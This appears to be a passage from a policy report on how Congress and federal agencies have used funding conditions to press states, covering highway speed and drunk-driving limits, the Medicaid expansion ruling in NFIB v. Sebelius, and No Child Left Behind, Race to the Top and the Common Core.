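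Nevada sued, arguing that the threat of losing about 95% of its highway funds left it no real choice. In the drinking-age case, South Dakota had risked only 5% of the money from certain programs. The Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, ruled for the government in *Nevada v. Skinner* (1989) without deciding whether 95% was too much.

Judge Stephen Reinhardt, who wrote the opinion, doubted that courts could apply a limit on coercion. He asked whether a judge should compare the threatened money with the whole highway program, the federal share of it or the state's total income. He also noted that Nevada had no income tax, and asked whether a state that could always raise its taxes was ever coerced or was "merely presented with hard political choices." Nevada had offered no definition of coercion that would answer these questions.

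Reinhardt then decided the case on a ground that made them irrelevant. He reasoned that Congress could have imposed a speed limit directly under its power over interstate commerce, because highways carry much of the country's trade and the limit saved fuel and prevented accidents. Since withholding money was milder than a direct command, in his view Congress could do that too, however large the sum.

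Later Supreme Court decisions undercut Reinhardt's argument. He assumed that Congress could order a state to adopt a speed limit, but the Court ruled out such orders three years later in *New York v. United States*, and in 2012 it enforced the limit on coercion. His reasoning would otherwise help defenders of a funding condition aimed at state AI laws, because Congress could regulate most commercial AI products under the same power over commerce.

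### Higher speeds and deaths after 1995

In November 1995, Congress abolished the national speed limit and repealed the helmet transfer in the same statute. All states have since raised limits on rural interstates, in some cases above 65 mph, and many have also raised them on urban interstates and other roads.

In *Long-term effects of repealing the national maximum speed limit*, Friedman, Hedeker and Richter (2009) modeled road deaths from 1995 to 2005 and attributed a 3.2% increase to the higher limits. The effect was largest on rural interstates (9.1%), followed by urban interstates (4.0%). They estimated 12,545 additional deaths over the whole period, with a 95% confidence interval from 8,739 to 16,352.

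That interval reflects only statistical uncertainty within the model, which may mix the effect of higher limits with the effects of other changes in those years, such as heavier traffic or safer cars. This risk is greatest for rural interstates, because every state raised its limits there, leaving none for comparison. The direction of the effect is easy to believe, since crashes at higher speeds are more severe.

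*Toward an Effective Long-Term Strategy for Preventing Motor Vehicle Crashes and Injuries* disputes Friedman and colleagues' recommendation to lower speed limits and enforce them with cameras. It points out that 77% of deaths in 2008 occurred at speeds of 55 mph or below, and that lower limits increase travel time and require policing. This is a fair argument about priorities, but it doesn't challenge the estimate of deaths after repeal.

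### A bonus and then a penalty for the 0.08 limit

In the 1990s most states set the legal limit for drivers at a blood alcohol concentration of 0.10%. Safety groups wanted laws that made driving at 0.08% an offense, even if the police could not show that the driver was impaired. Early in 1998 the Senate voted to penalize states without such a law, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Drunk Driving*. That June, Congress instead offered $500 million in grants over six years to states with a 0.08% law.

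Few states adopted the 0.08 limit in response to the grants. NHTSA and FHWA's *Operation of Motor Vehicles by Intoxicated Persons* (2003), a proposed rule from the two federal highway agencies, lists 16 states that had passed 0.08 laws before the program began. The agencies count two more states, Washington and Texas, and the District of Columbia in the program's first 28 months. But Washington had passed its law in March 1998, before the grants existed. By date of passage, only Texas and Kentucky enacted qualifying laws while the grants were the only incentive. Eleven states had done so in roughly the five years before the grants began, so the grants did not speed up adoption.

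Congress authorized a modest $80 million in grants for fiscal 2000, according to PolicyRisk's *Title 23, §163*, which reproduces the statute. Seventeen states and the District of Columbia qualified that year, so the average grant would have been about $4.4 million.

On October 23, 2000, Congress added a penalty for states without a 0.08 law by October 1, 2003. They would lose 2% of certain highway funds in fiscal 2004, rising by two percentage points a year to 8% in fiscal 2007. Fifteen states passed qualifying laws in the next two years, and by 2005 every state had one.

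Louisiana's timing suggests that the penalty mattered more than the bonus. Its legislature passed a 0.08 law in June 2001 but delayed it until September 30, 2003, the day before the penalty took effect. The state gave up two years of possible bonus payments to keep the old limit as long as it could without losing highway money.

The comparison is not perfectly controlled, because Congress kept paying the bonus through fiscal 2003 and states that acted after October 2000 therefore faced both a bonus and a penalty. The penalty may also have worked because more money was at stake, rather than because legislators mind losing existing funds more than they value new ones. Still, 15 states acted in two years, after two in the previous 28 months, and that increase is too large to attribute to a general trend. The 1991 helmet measures also suggest that the penalty mattered, since a small bonus and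 a penalty that cost states no money had almost no effect.

NHTSA and FHWA cite an estimate that 0.08 laws in all 50 states would have saved 590 lives in 1997. The figure comes from research that NHTSA sponsored in support of the lower limit. In a separate study, Boston University researchers compared the first five states to adopt 0.08 with five nearby states that kept 0.10, and found that the share of fatal crashes involving drivers at or above 0.08 fell by 16%. Some of the early states had also begun suspending drunk drivers' licenses before conviction, so the lower limit may not explain the whole drop.

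### Why some rules lasted

A penalty seems to last longest when no state loses money under it. Both penalties that Congress abandoned were about to cost states money, or had recently put their funding at risk. States that refuse a condition have a strong reason to ask their members of Congress to remove it, and states that complied unwillingly will support them. Every state had adopted the 0.08 limit by the second year of the penalty, so none had a continuing loss to complain about.

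It also matters whom a rule affects. Most drivers broke the 55 mph limit at some point, and motorcyclists who disliked helmets had to wear one on every ride. Lowering the blood-alcohol limit from 0.10 to 0.08 affected people who drove after drinking heavily, which few politicians would defend in public. Some states might therefore keep the 0.08 limit without the penalty, but Congress has not tested this.

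The speed limit lasted more than 20 years while the penalty remained, though every state eventually abandoned it on rural interstates. A funding penalty can therefore keep an unpopular rule in place for a long time, at least on paper. Of these cases, the helmet laws that survived in 12 states are the best evidence that a rule can outlast the penalty, although they also show how uneven the result may be.

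| Rule | Size of penalty | Penalty in force | What happened when Congress lifted it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helmets for all riders | Safety grants and 10% of highway construction funds | 1967–1976 | 27 states repealed or narrowed their laws by 1980 |
| Helmets for all riders, second attempt | 1.5% of certain highway funds moved to safety programs, with 3% planned for later years | Fiscal 1995 | Arkansas, Texas, Kentucky and Louisiana dropped universal laws between 1997 and 1999 |
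| 55-mile-per-hour limit | Approval of all federally aided highway projects, and up to 10% of aid if most drivers exceeded 55 | 1974–1995 | Every state raised limits on rural interstates |
| 0.08% blood alcohol limit | 2% of certain highway funds, rising to 8%; 6% since fiscal 2012 | Since October 2003 | Congress has not lifted it |

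## Medicaid expansion and the limit on coercion

In the highway cases, states risked losing at most their road money. Congress put far more at stake in the Affordable Care Act of 2010, which required states to cover millions more people under Medicaid or risk losing all their federal Medicaid funds. On June 28, 2012, the Supreme Court held in *NFIB v. Sebelius* that this threat was unconstitutional. Congress could still offer money for the new coverage, and 40 states have since accepted it.

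### What Congress demanded

The federal government and the states share the cost of Medicaid. Every state has chosen to take part and so must follow federal rules on whom to cover. Before 2010, those rules did not require states to cover all adults below a certain income. Many states left out childless adults and covered parents only if they were very poor. The Affordable Care Act required states to cover nearly all adults under 65 with incomes up to 133% of the federal poverty level, starting in 2014.

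States would have paid little of the extra cost of expansion. The Congressional Research Service's *Medicaid and Federal Grant Conditions After NFIB v. Sebelius* cites official forecasts that expansion would add about 16 million people to Medicaid by the end of the decade. Federal spending would rise by $434 billion by 2020 and state spending by at least $20 billion, so states would pay less than 5% of the increase. For people already in Medicaid, the federal government paid between 50% and 83% of the cost, depending on the state. KFF's *What Does the Outcome of the Midterm Elections Mean for Medicaid Expansion?* explains that the federal government offered to pay 100% for the new group for three years, with the rate then falling in steps to 90% from 2020.

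If a state refused to expand Medicaid, the Secretary of Health and Human Services could withhold all its Medicaid money, including the money for people it already covered. Twenty-six states joined a lawsuit against this threat. They argued that Medicaid made up 40% of the federal funds they received, so no state could afford to leave the program.

The Eleventh Circuit, a federal appeals court, ruled against the states. It noted that Congress had reserved the right to change Medicaid from the start, and that the federal government would bear most of the cost. States also had nearly four years to decide or design a replacement program, and the Secretary could withhold only part of the money. No court had yet struck down a condition on a grant to a state as coercive.

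### Why seven justices found coercion

Justices Stephen Breyer and Elena Kagan joined Chief Justice John Roberts's opinion on Medicaid. Justices Antonin Scalia, Anthony Kennedy, Clarence Thomas and Samuel Alito dissented from other parts of the ruling but also found the Medicaid threat coercive. Because Roberts gave narrower reasons, several appeals courts treat his opinion as binding. He relied on the amount of money at risk, the use of existing funds to push states into a new program, and the lack of warning.

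Roberts put the potential loss of Medicaid funding at more than 10% of a state's overall budget. Medicaid accounted for over 20% of the average state's spending, and the federal government paid at least half of that. In *Dole*, South Dakota had risked less than half of one percent of its budget, so it could refuse the drinking age "not merely in theory but in fact." By contrast, Roberts called the threat to Medicaid funding "a gun to the head." He thought it made no difference that expansion would cost the states little, because a robber who demands "your money or your life" coerces the victim whether the victim has one dollar or $500.

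Roberts accepted that Congress may set terms for how states use a grant, because those terms ensure that the money serves the purpose Congress chose. But according to the Congressional Research Service's *Spending Clause Conditions and the Coronavirus State Fiscal Recovery Fund*, he saw threats to end "other significant independent grants" as a way of pressuring states to change their policies.

This reasoning applied only if the expansion was a separate program from the Medicaid that states already ran. Roberts thought it was, calling the change "a shift in kind, not merely degree." The original program had served four groups of needy people: the disabled, the blind, the elderly, and families with dependent children. Under the Act, states would cover everyone under 65 with income below a set level, as part of a national plan for universal health insurance. Congress had also funded the new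 group separately, at a higher rate, and given it less comprehensive benefits.

The government argued that states had been warned, because the Social Security Act, which contains the Medicaid law, reserves Congress's right "to alter, amend, or repeal any provision." Roberts replied that a state joining Medicaid could hardly have expected Congress to use that clause to transform the program so dramatically. He compared a grant to a contract, whose terms one side may not change by surprise after the other has accepted. This goes further than the ordinary requirement of clear notice. Any state official could see in 2010 what the Affordable Care Act required, but by then the states had relied on Medicaid money for decades.

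### Ginsburg's reply

Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg, joined by Justice Sonia Sotomayor, considered Medicaid a single program, which Congress had amended more than 50 times since 1965. Between 1988 and 1990, Congress had required states to cover pregnant women and children under six in families with incomes up to 133% of the poverty level, and older children up to 100%. Those changes made millions more people eligible, and states that didn't comply also risked losing all their Medicaid funds. Roberts answered that the earlier changes had stayed within an original category, needy families with children.

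His answer gives great weight to the kind of person covered and little to the number of people or the cost. The separate funding and benefits were better evidence for his view, since Congress itself had treated the new group separately. But Congress provided the separate funding to give states a better deal. If it had paid for the new enrollees at the old rates, expansion would have cost states more and looked more like ordinary Medicaid. Ginsburg also pointed out that Congress could have repealed Medicaid and enacted a larger version in its place. States would then have faced the same choice between covering everyone and getting nothing, yet nobody could have called the larger program an addition to an existing one.

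She also considered expansion obviously related to Medicaid's purpose. Health insurance for poor adults is closer to Medicaid's purpose than beer sales are to the purpose of highway aid. A condition can therefore satisfy the relatedness limit and still be coercive.

### How much money, and which reasons

Roberts declined to say where coercion begins. The threshold lies somewhere between a threatened loss of half of one percent of a state's budget, which is too little, and 10%, which is enough. If it is near 10%, the limit may apply to hardly any grant except Medicaid, since even highway aid is far smaller. Congress could reach that level by threatening several programs at once, but it rarely does.

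It's also unclear whether a state must show all three of the problems Roberts identified. The Congressional Research Service concluded soon after the decision that a condition probably fails only if it threatens existing funds, serves a new and independent program, and puts a significant part of the state's budget at risk. Roberts's acceptance of the earlier Medicaid amendments supports this reading. All of a state's Medicaid money depended on complying with them, so a large sum at stake can't make a condition coercive by itself.

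A new condition on existing funding can't be coercive just because it is new. South Dakota already relied on highway aid when Congress added the drinking-age condition, and the Court upheld it. In its 2026 report on funding conditions, the Congressional Research Service describes the limit more broadly, writing that Congress may not tie money a state has come to rely on to "a new kind of requirement." Taken literally, that would rule out the drinking-age condition too. The amount at risk must still matter, which makes it harder for a state to challenge a threat to a smaller grant, such as its broadband money.

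Advance warning may be a separate requirement, or its absence may only explain why Roberts cared whether the program was new. If it is a separate requirement, Congress could satisfy it by announcing a condition when it first creates a grant, so that states know the terms before they come to depend on the money.

### Coercion claims since 2012

Lower courts have usually asked whether a challenged condition more closely resembles the one in *Dole* or the one in *NFIB*. They look at whether the government has attached a new kind of demand to existing funds, whether it threatens other grants, and how much of the state's budget is at risk. The Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, wrote in 2024 that the line "lies somewhere between Dole and NFIB," which is accurate but gives states little guidance on whether to sue.

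The appeals court rulings that the Congressional Research Service discusses mostly favored the federal government. In *Mayhew v. Burwell* (2014), the First Circuit upheld another part of the Affordable Care Act, which required states to maintain their Medicaid coverage. A state that cut coverage too early risked losing its Medicaid money, but the court found that the requirement did not create a new program. In a 2020 case about conditions on Justice Department policing grants, the Second Circuit found the conditions much closer to those in *Dole*. States could lose a whole year's grant, but the grant was a small part of their budgets.

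The Fifth Circuit reached a similar result in *Gruver v. Louisiana State University* (2020), where the university risked losing just under 10% of its funding. The judges compared this with South Dakota's highway money. But their figure was a share of one university's budget, while Roberts's 10% was a share of a state's whole budget. The same grant can look small or large depending on which budget a court uses, which is one of the difficulties Judge Reinhardt had raised in the Nevada speed limit case.

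Some judges doubt that the limit applies when the government controls only how a state spends federal money. The D.C. Circuit raised this doubt in 2015 in a dispute over air pollution rules. The penalty, which resembled the 1991 helmet measure, would redirect some of a noncompliant state's highway funds to programs that Congress had chosen.

Both rulings in the report that found coercion came from district courts, the lowest level of the federal court system, and concerned demands by the executive branch. In 2019 a federal judge in New York ruled against a Department of Health and Human Services regulation on health workers with religious or moral objections to certain procedures. The judge wrote that states that broke it risked losing "not a small percentage" of their federal health care funding "but literally all of it." The judge also found that the rule would transform the existing regulations,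 much as Roberts had said of the Medicaid expansion.

The more recent case, *American Association of University Professors v. Trump* (2025), concerned the University of California. The administration had threatened the university's research grants, student aid and health care payments together. Federal money supplied more than half of the university's research funding and nearly a third of its operating budget, and the judge compared the threat to the one in *NFIB*. An appeal was dismissed in February 2026, so the Ninth Circuit did not rule on that reasoning.

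Private recipients have had less success with the coercion argument. When nursing homes challenged federal rules on arbitration agreements with residents, a judge in Arkansas said they had made themselves dependent on Medicare and Medicaid. The Eighth Circuit seemed to agree that *NFIB* concerned only states, though it decided the case on other grounds. A company challenging a condition on AI laws would therefore probably need a state to argue coercion.

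### What states did once they had a choice

Roberts kept the expansion and removed only the threat to existing funds. The Medicaid law contains a clause directing courts to preserve the rest of the law if one provision is invalid, and he was confident that Congress would have wanted this result. Ginsburg and Sotomayor voted for the same remedy, which gave it a majority. A state that declined to expand would now lose only the money for the newly eligible group.

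Twenty-four states and the District of Columbia began covering that group on January 1, 2014, the first day of the program. Sixteen more followed over the next ten years, according to the start dates in KFF's *Status of State Action on the Medicaid Expansion Decision* (2026).

| Year expansion began | States | Number that adopted by ballot initiative | Number that had joined the lawsuit |
|---|---|---|---|
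| 2014 | 26 | 0 | 8 |
| 2015 | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| 2016 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| 2019 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 2020 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 2021 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| 2023 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Not adopted | 10 | – | 9 |

Seventeen of the 26 states that sued have now expanded Medicaid. Their objection to the threat may still have been sincere, since a state can want a program and oppose being forced into it. The officials who sued were also often not the ones who later decided on expansion.

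Of the nine states that joined the expansion from 2019 onward, seven did so through ballot initiatives. Voters in those states were apparently more willing to take the money than their legislators. Support also crossed party lines. KFF's *Medicaid Expansion is a Red and Blue State Issue* counted 19 expansion states with Republican governors after the 2024 presidential election.

The offer worked much better than the 1998 bonus for states with a 0.08% blood alcohol limit, probably because it was much larger. But some states turned it down that very likely would have expanded Medicaid under the original threat. Every state adopted a drinking age of 21 when threatened with a much smaller penalty, but ten states have not expanded Medicaid after almost thirteen years, even though the federal government would pay 90% of the cost. Opposition to the Affordable Care Act may explain much of the difference,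 since raising the drinking age never divided the parties in the same way.

### Less money and new terms since 2025

No state that expanded Medicaid has reversed the expansion, but the federal government has kept paying 90% of the cost. Thirteen states have "trigger" laws that would end their expansions or reopen the decision if that share fell. Like the expiry clauses that Texas and Kansas attached to their drinking ages, these laws are fairly direct evidence that legislators' support depended on the federal money.

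In 2025 Congress made expansion less attractive without cutting the 90% federal share. That year's budget law ended a bonus for newly expanding states, introduced a work requirement and restricted funding in ways that hit full expansion states harder, according to Whitehead's *These Governors-Elect Campaigned on Expanding Medicaid. It Won't Be Easy* (2026). The bonus had raised the federal share of a state's other Medicaid costs by five percentage points for two years. Starting in January 2027, states may remove people who do not meet the work requirement, but they do not have to until July 1, according to PBS News' *U.S. gives states another 6 months before they have to remove people* (2026).

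States that expanded Medicaid before 2025 must now run the expansion on terms they did not agree to at the time. A coercion claim against the work requirement would probably be difficult, because the requirement limits whom the program's own money can cover. Roberts treated such rules as an ordinary part of a grant. A state might have some argument based on his objection to surprise changes, but the requirement restricts coverage rather than creating another program.

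The November 2026 elections could still lead more states to expand Medicaid. Voters in Georgia, Kansas, Texas and Wisconsin elected governors who had campaigned on expansion, which could cover more than a million people across the four states. The new governors will have to persuade their legislatures to approve it with less federal money to offer than their predecessors had. In Florida, supporters are now aiming for a ballot measure in 2028.

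Efforts to reverse existing expansions have not succeeded so far. A panel of Idaho lawmakers suggested repeal in December 2025, but Governor Brad Little opposed it, according to Becker's *7 Medicaid expansion updates in 2026*. In South Dakota, the legislature asked voters to approve an amendment that would end expanded coverage if the federal share fell below 90%. Voters wrote the expansion into the state constitution in 2022, according to the South Dakota Secretary of State's *2026 Ballot Question Pamphlet*.

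On November 3, 2026, South Dakotans rejected the amendment, which would have made Medicaid expansion depend on the federal share that helped pay for it (Wetsch, 2026, *Citizenship voting, unclaimed property issues pass*). The state had previously fought both the drinking-age condition and the Medicaid threat in the Supreme Court. The vote is good evidence of support for the program, though it cost the state nothing at the time. If Congress cut the federal share, South Dakota would have to replace the lost money or ask its voters again.

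## School testing, Race to the Top and the Common Core

Congress was more cautious with schools than with the Medicaid expansion, where it specified exactly whom states had to cover. Under the No Child Left Behind Act, states that took federal education money had to set academic standards and test students against them. But each state wrote its own standards and chose its own passing mark, which many set low. The Obama administration then used competitive grants and waivers to push states toward stricter and more uniform standards, until Congress ended that pressure in 2015.

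### A passing mark of the state's own choosing

President George W. Bush signed the No Child Left Behind Act on January 8, 2002. It added new requirements to Title I, the main federal aid program for schools with many poor students. By the 2005–06 school year, according to the Congressional Research Service's *K-12 Education*, states had to test students in reading and mathematics every year in grades 3 through 8.

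The Sixth Circuit's *Pontiac School Dist v. Sec US Dept Ed* (2009) describes the rest of the bargain. A school made "adequate yearly progress" only if enough of its students passed, overall and within groups such as poor students, students with disabilities and racial minorities. A school that fell short two years in a row had to let its students transfer. Continued failure could lead to a new curriculum, the replacement of most of the staff or conversion to a charter school, which is publicly funded but independently run. The required pass rate was to approach 100% by 2014. Title I paid out nearly $14 billion in 2008, 60% more than in 2001, and no state refused the money.

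The simplest way for a state to protect its schools from these sanctions was to make its test easy to pass. Another condition in the same Act required every state to take part in the National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP), a federal test given to samples of students in each state. Statisticians could use NAEP as a common scale to check how hard each state's test was to pass. If 70% of a state's fourth graders passed the state test, they estimated that its passing mark was equivalent to the NAEP score that 70% of the state's fourth graders reached.

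The National Center for Education Statistics' *Mapping 2005 State Proficiency Standards Onto the NAEP Scales* (2007) compared the scores that 32 states required for proficiency in grade 4 reading. Mississippi's standard was equivalent to a NAEP score of 161 and Massachusetts's to 234. That gap was more than twice the 30 points between NAEP's thresholds for Basic (208) and Proficient (238). Mississippi reported that 88% of its fourth graders were proficient, and Massachusetts 48%. Across the 32 states, higher standards were so strongly correlated with lower proficiency rates (−0.88) that the reported rates mostly reflected where each state had set its standard.

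State tests and NAEP do not measure exactly the same skills, and the agency warns against treating NAEP's levels as the correct ones. These cautions matter when the gap is a few points, but they matter little when it is 73 points.

It is less clear that states lowered their marks to escape the sanctions. The National Center for Education Statistics' *Mapping State Proficiency Standards Onto the NAEP Scales* covers 79 cases in which a state substantially changed a test between 2005 and 2009, counting each grade and subject separately. The mark became easier to reach in 40 cases and harder in 25. But among 34 such changes between 2007 and 2009, it became harder in 21 and easier in only 5. The evidence on reported progress is more damaging. Of 40 states with comparable tests in 2007 and 2009, 17 to 22, depending on the grade and subject, reported better trends than NAEP showed.

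States complied nominally with the 55 mph speed limit by posting it, but drivers ignored it. With school testing, states did exactly what the law required, yet a child could be rated proficient in Mississippi with a score far below the passing mark in Massachusetts.

### Two lawsuits over unpaid costs

Opponents who went to court complained mainly about cost. A clause in the Act says nothing in it authorizes federal officials to make states "spend any funds or incur any costs not paid for under this Act." In 2005 nine school districts in Michigan, Texas and Vermont sued, along with the National Education Association, a teachers' union. They argued that the districts did not have to meet the Act's requirements where federal money fell short, and alleged that Congress had provided $30.8 billion less for Title I over five years than the Act authorized.

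A district judge dismissed the case, reading the clause as a limit on what officials could add to the Act, not on the Act's own requirements. In 2008 a three-judge panel of the Sixth Circuit revived it, two to one, because the Act did not give states clear notice of who would pay (Congressional Research Service, *The No Child Left Behind Act and “Unfunded Mandates”*, 2010). The full court then reheard the case and split eight to eight, which left the dismissal in place without setting a precedent.

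Judge Jeffrey Sutton, who voted to dismiss, thought the districts' reading would destroy the Act's bargain, which gave schools unusual freedom over how to spend their federal money in return for showing results. Nobody could say in advance what results would cost. If an extra hour of school each day failed to raise scores, a district could always claim that it needed money for another. Judge Guy Cole replied that states had no clear notice, because this clause seemed to promise the opposite of what the government now demanded. Cole's reading fits the text of the clause better, though Sutton's better explains how the Act worked as a whole. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case on June 7, 2010 (Walsh, 2010, *Supreme Court Declines to Hear NEA's Challenge to NCLB*).

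Connecticut brought its own suit in August 2005, after the Secretary of Education refused to let it test students every other year. Connecticut put its own spending on the Act from 2002 to 2008 at $41.6 million or more, according to *Appeals Court Upholds Dismissal of NCLB Case* (Walsh, 2010). It also argued that the threat to all its federal education funds was coercive. The NAACP joined the case on the federal government's side. In a brief in the Michigan case, it had warned that a ruling for the districts would let schools evade their duties to poor and minority children.

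The Second Circuit's *Connecticut v. Duncan* (2010) did not decide the cost claim or the coercion claim. The judges considered both premature because the state had not yet presented its arguments to the Education Department, which might have found cheaper ways for it to comply. Connecticut had also continued to comply with the Act, so it faced no penalty. The court upheld the denial of the waivers but left the state free to try again. SCOTUSblog's *Connecticut v. Duncan* records that the Supreme Court declined to hear the case on February 22, 2011.

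This reasoning is awkward for a cautious state, because complying while it sues weakens its lawsuit. Sutton and Cole both thought the Michigan, Texas and Vermont districts could sue without first risking their funds, though they disagreed about nearly everything else.

### Race to the Top

While these cases were in the courts, federal officials had started to reward particular school policies. The economic stimulus law of February 2009 set aside $4.35 billion for Race to the Top, a discretionary grant program. Congress named a few broad priorities and left the Education Department to decide which policies would earn points, how many states would win and how much each would get, the political scientist William Howell writes in Education Next's *Results of President Obama's Race to the Top*. States could gain points for adopting new standards, linking teacher evaluations to test scores or encouraging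 charter schools.

Forty states and the District of Columbia entered the first round of Race to the Top during a budget crisis, and only Tennessee and Delaware won. Tennessee's award of roughly $500 million equaled 10% of its school budget for one year, and Delaware's $120 million equaled 5.7%. After two more rounds, 18 states and the District had received grants.

Howell and a research team recorded which of the rewarded policies each state enacted between 2001 and 2014. On average, states enacted about 10% of them from 2001 to 2008 and 68% from 2009 to 2014. By 2014, the winning states had enacted 88%, states that applied and lost 68%, and the four states that never applied 56%.

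The federal government got many of these policy changes without paying for them. Illinois changed how it evaluated teachers before it submitted its first application. After losing two rounds, it passed further measures and then won a small grant. California rewrote its education laws to improve its chances but never won, and it had not revoked any of the changes when Howell wrote.

These figures overstate the competition's effect, since states chose whether to apply and the most eager were probably the most likely to win. The adoption rate among states that never applied is also hard to interpret. Howell thinks they were keeping up with their neighbors, and cites Alaska, whose governor defended a 2012 rule on teacher evaluation by pointing to what other states had done. But Alaska was also seeking a federal waiver that required such a rule. Howell correctly notes that the waivers came too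 late to explain the surge of 2009 and 2010, but his comparison runs to 2014, so they may explain some later adoptions.

Better evidence comes from a comparison with three similar policies that earned no points, such as tougher high school graduation requirements. Winners also adopted more of these than states that never applied, but their lead was more than twice as large for the policies that earned points. States were also more likely to adopt policies they had promised in their applications, by an estimated 21 percentage points among winners and 31 among losing applicants, though not all of these estimates were statistically significant.

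*Race to the Top's Impact on Student Achievement, State Policy Unclear* (Klein, 2016) reports that the Education Department's own research arm found no firm evidence of a long-term effect on student achievement or state policy. The policy finding doesn't necessarily contradict Howell's, because a comparison between winners and other states will miss any change that the competition caused in both. Howell made no claim about achievement, but he did find that charter school enrollment grew no faster than before, even though many states had loosened their charter laws.

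*Presidential Prescriptions for State Policy* (Howell and Magazinnik, 2017) calls the Race to the Top competitions "highly prescriptive but entirely voluntary." Education Week (2015) reported that Howell also expected the resulting policies to be less vulnerable in court than No Child Left Behind. He was probably right, at least about coercion, because a state that lost a competition kept the funding it already had. The stimulus law had also left the scoring to the Department of Education.

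### Waivers in return for new policies

The old law's 2014 deadline gave the administration a second way to influence state policy. Schools across the country were going to miss the required pass rate of nearly 100%, and Congress had not agreed on a replacement for the Act. In September 2011, Education Secretary Arne Duncan offered states relief from the deadline and many of the sanctions. In return, a state had to adopt standards that prepared students for college and careers, focus on its weakest schools, and make growth in student test scores a significant part of teacher evaluations. More than 40 states accepted.

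The Act allowed the Secretary to waive most of its requirements if a waiver would improve teaching and student achievement, but it did not mention asking for new policies in exchange. Duncan's defenders could argue that he had to judge each state's alternative plan anyway, and was only announcing in advance what he would approve. This argument is reasonably convincing for a plan to fix weak schools, but less so for the rule on teacher evaluations, which Congress had never imposed. States that wanted waivers had little reason to challenge the conditions in court.

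Washington State lost its waiver in April 2014, after its legislature declined to require the use of state test scores in evaluating teachers. The state kept its Title I money but was again subject to the old rules, so most of its schools counted as failing and districts had to reserve part of their funds for tutoring and transfers. The department had used rules that Congress no longer defended to penalize the state for refusing a policy that Congress had never asked states to adopt.

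### The Common Core's adoption and retreat

The Common Core is a set of standards for what students should know in English and mathematics at each grade. Associations of governors and state school chiefs began drafting it in 2009, and nearly every state joined the effort. The final text appeared in June 2010. By the end of 2011, 45 states and the District of Columbia had adopted it in full, and Minnesota had adopted the English part.

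Federal money affected the speed of adoption more clearly than the outcome. Race to the Top offered 40 of its 500 points for developing and adopting common standards, and second-round applicants had until August 2, 2010 to adopt them. The rules did not name the Common Core, but no other standards fit the description. State boards of education approved it within weeks of its publication, often before most parents or legislators had heard of it. The U.S. Department of Education also gave about $330 million to two groups of states to write shared tests.

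Opposition grew once the standards reached classrooms. Conservatives called them a federal takeover. This was an exaggeration, but the grants and waivers made it easier to believe. Teachers' unions objected to judging their members by the new tests, and some parents kept their children home on test days. Indiana became the first state to repeal the Common Core, in March 2014, and Oklahoma and South Carolina passed repeal laws within months.

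Repeal often changed less than it appeared to. Indiana's replacement repeated so much of the Common Core that many who had campaigned for repeal opposed it as well. Arizona, Florida and Iowa gave the standards local names and kept nearly all of the text. Oklahoma was among the states that made a real break. It went back to its earlier standards while it wrote new ones, and in August 2014 the Education Department withdrew its waiver. The department restored the waiver in November, after the state's public colleges certified that the earlier standards were good enough, but by then opponents could cite the withdrawal as a real example of federal punishment.

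In December 2015, Congress replaced No Child Left Behind with the Every Student Succeeds Act, which passed the Senate 85 to 12. The new law forbids the Secretary of Education from making grants or waivers conditional on the Common Core or any other particular standards. It ended the Duncan waivers and dropped the requirement for test-based teacher evaluations. Congress kept annual testing but let states set their own goals and choose most of the remedies for weak schools. Its testing requirement has lasted more than two decades, compared with about four years for the department's conditions.

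### Stricter marks after the pressure ended

The later mapping studies show what states did once this pressure ended. *Mapping State Proficiency Standards Onto the NAEP Scales* (Yee and Cramer, 2026) compares 2013, 2019 and 2022, and the National Center for Education Statistics has published preliminary results for 2024. The table combines these results with those from the earlier studies of grade 4 reading.

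| Year | States compared | States with a passing mark below NAEP Basic | Gap between strictest and most lenient mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2005 | 32 | 22 | 73 points |
| 2009 | 50 | 35 | 60 to 71 points, across grades and subjects |
| 2013 | 48 | 26 | 76 points |
| 2019 | 48 | 1 | 38 points |
| 2022 | 48 | 2 | 49 points |
| 2024 (preliminary) | 51 | 3 | Not yet published |

States raised their proficiency cutoffs sharply between 2013 and 2019, when many were replacing their tests, and most kept the higher cutoffs long after Congress limited the Secretary of Education's authority. Some states without the Common Core also raised theirs. In 2022 the six strictest jurisdictions included Oklahoma, which had repealed it, and Alaska, which had never adopted it. Both states' cutoffs fell back to the Basic range in the 2024 results, although the simpler, preliminary method used for those results may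 account for some of the drop.

The new standards and tests may have led states to raise their passing marks. But No Child Left Behind had also penalized schools when any group of students fell below the mark, and the waivers and then the 2015 law removed most of that threat. A state could then set a demanding mark with less risk of penalties for its schools. If that explains the rise, the federal penalty had been causing some of the nominal compliance, and easing the penalty helped end it. The mapping studies can't separate the two explanations, and a stricter mark doesn't prove that children learned more.

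Shared tests did not last as well. One of the two federally funded groups broke up, and Yee and Cramer list only ten states that used tests from the other, Smarter Balanced, in 2022.

Joanne Weiss, a former chief of staff to Duncan, counted 38 states that had added student growth to their teacher evaluations. In Education Next's *Innovative Program Spurred Meaningful Education Reform*, she cited as a sign of success that states without grants had overwhelmingly kept their new policies. Frederick Hess of the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, predicted in the same debate that changes imposed from above would prove short-lived or ineffective, according to Education Next's *Race to the Top Competition Changes State Education Policies* (2015). Hess was closer to the truth on teacher evaluations. The National Council on Teacher Quality counted 43 states that required student growth data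 in 2015 and 34 in 2019. The rule affected teachers personally and repeatedly, as the helmet laws did motorcyclists, and teachers had unions to lobby against it, whereas few people organize against a passing mark.

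## Immigration and tax conditions: unclear terms and terms set by the executive

Few states sued over the Education Department's waiver terms, but federal conditions on tax cuts and immigration met far more resistance. States and cities that challenged these conditions in court have usually won by showing either that the law did not clearly state what they were agreeing to or that a federal agency had added a term without authority from Congress. Both are easier to prove than coercion because a judge does not have to decide how much money makes a condition coercive.

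### What a state has to be told

The clear-notice rule comes from *Pennhurst State School and Hospital v. Halderman* (1981). Congress had offered states money for services to people with developmental disabilities. Congress also declared, in a section of findings, that these people have a right to "appropriate treatment" in the setting that least restricts their liberty. Residents of a Pennsylvania institution argued that any state that took the money had to provide such treatment.

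The Supreme Court disagreed. It compared a grant to a contract, which a state cannot knowingly accept if it "is unable to ascertain what is expected of it," so Congress must state a condition unambiguously. The Court concluded that the findings expressed a general policy and imposed no duty. Congress had used the word "condition" elsewhere in the statute but not in the findings, and it had not authorized officials to withhold money from a state that ignored them.

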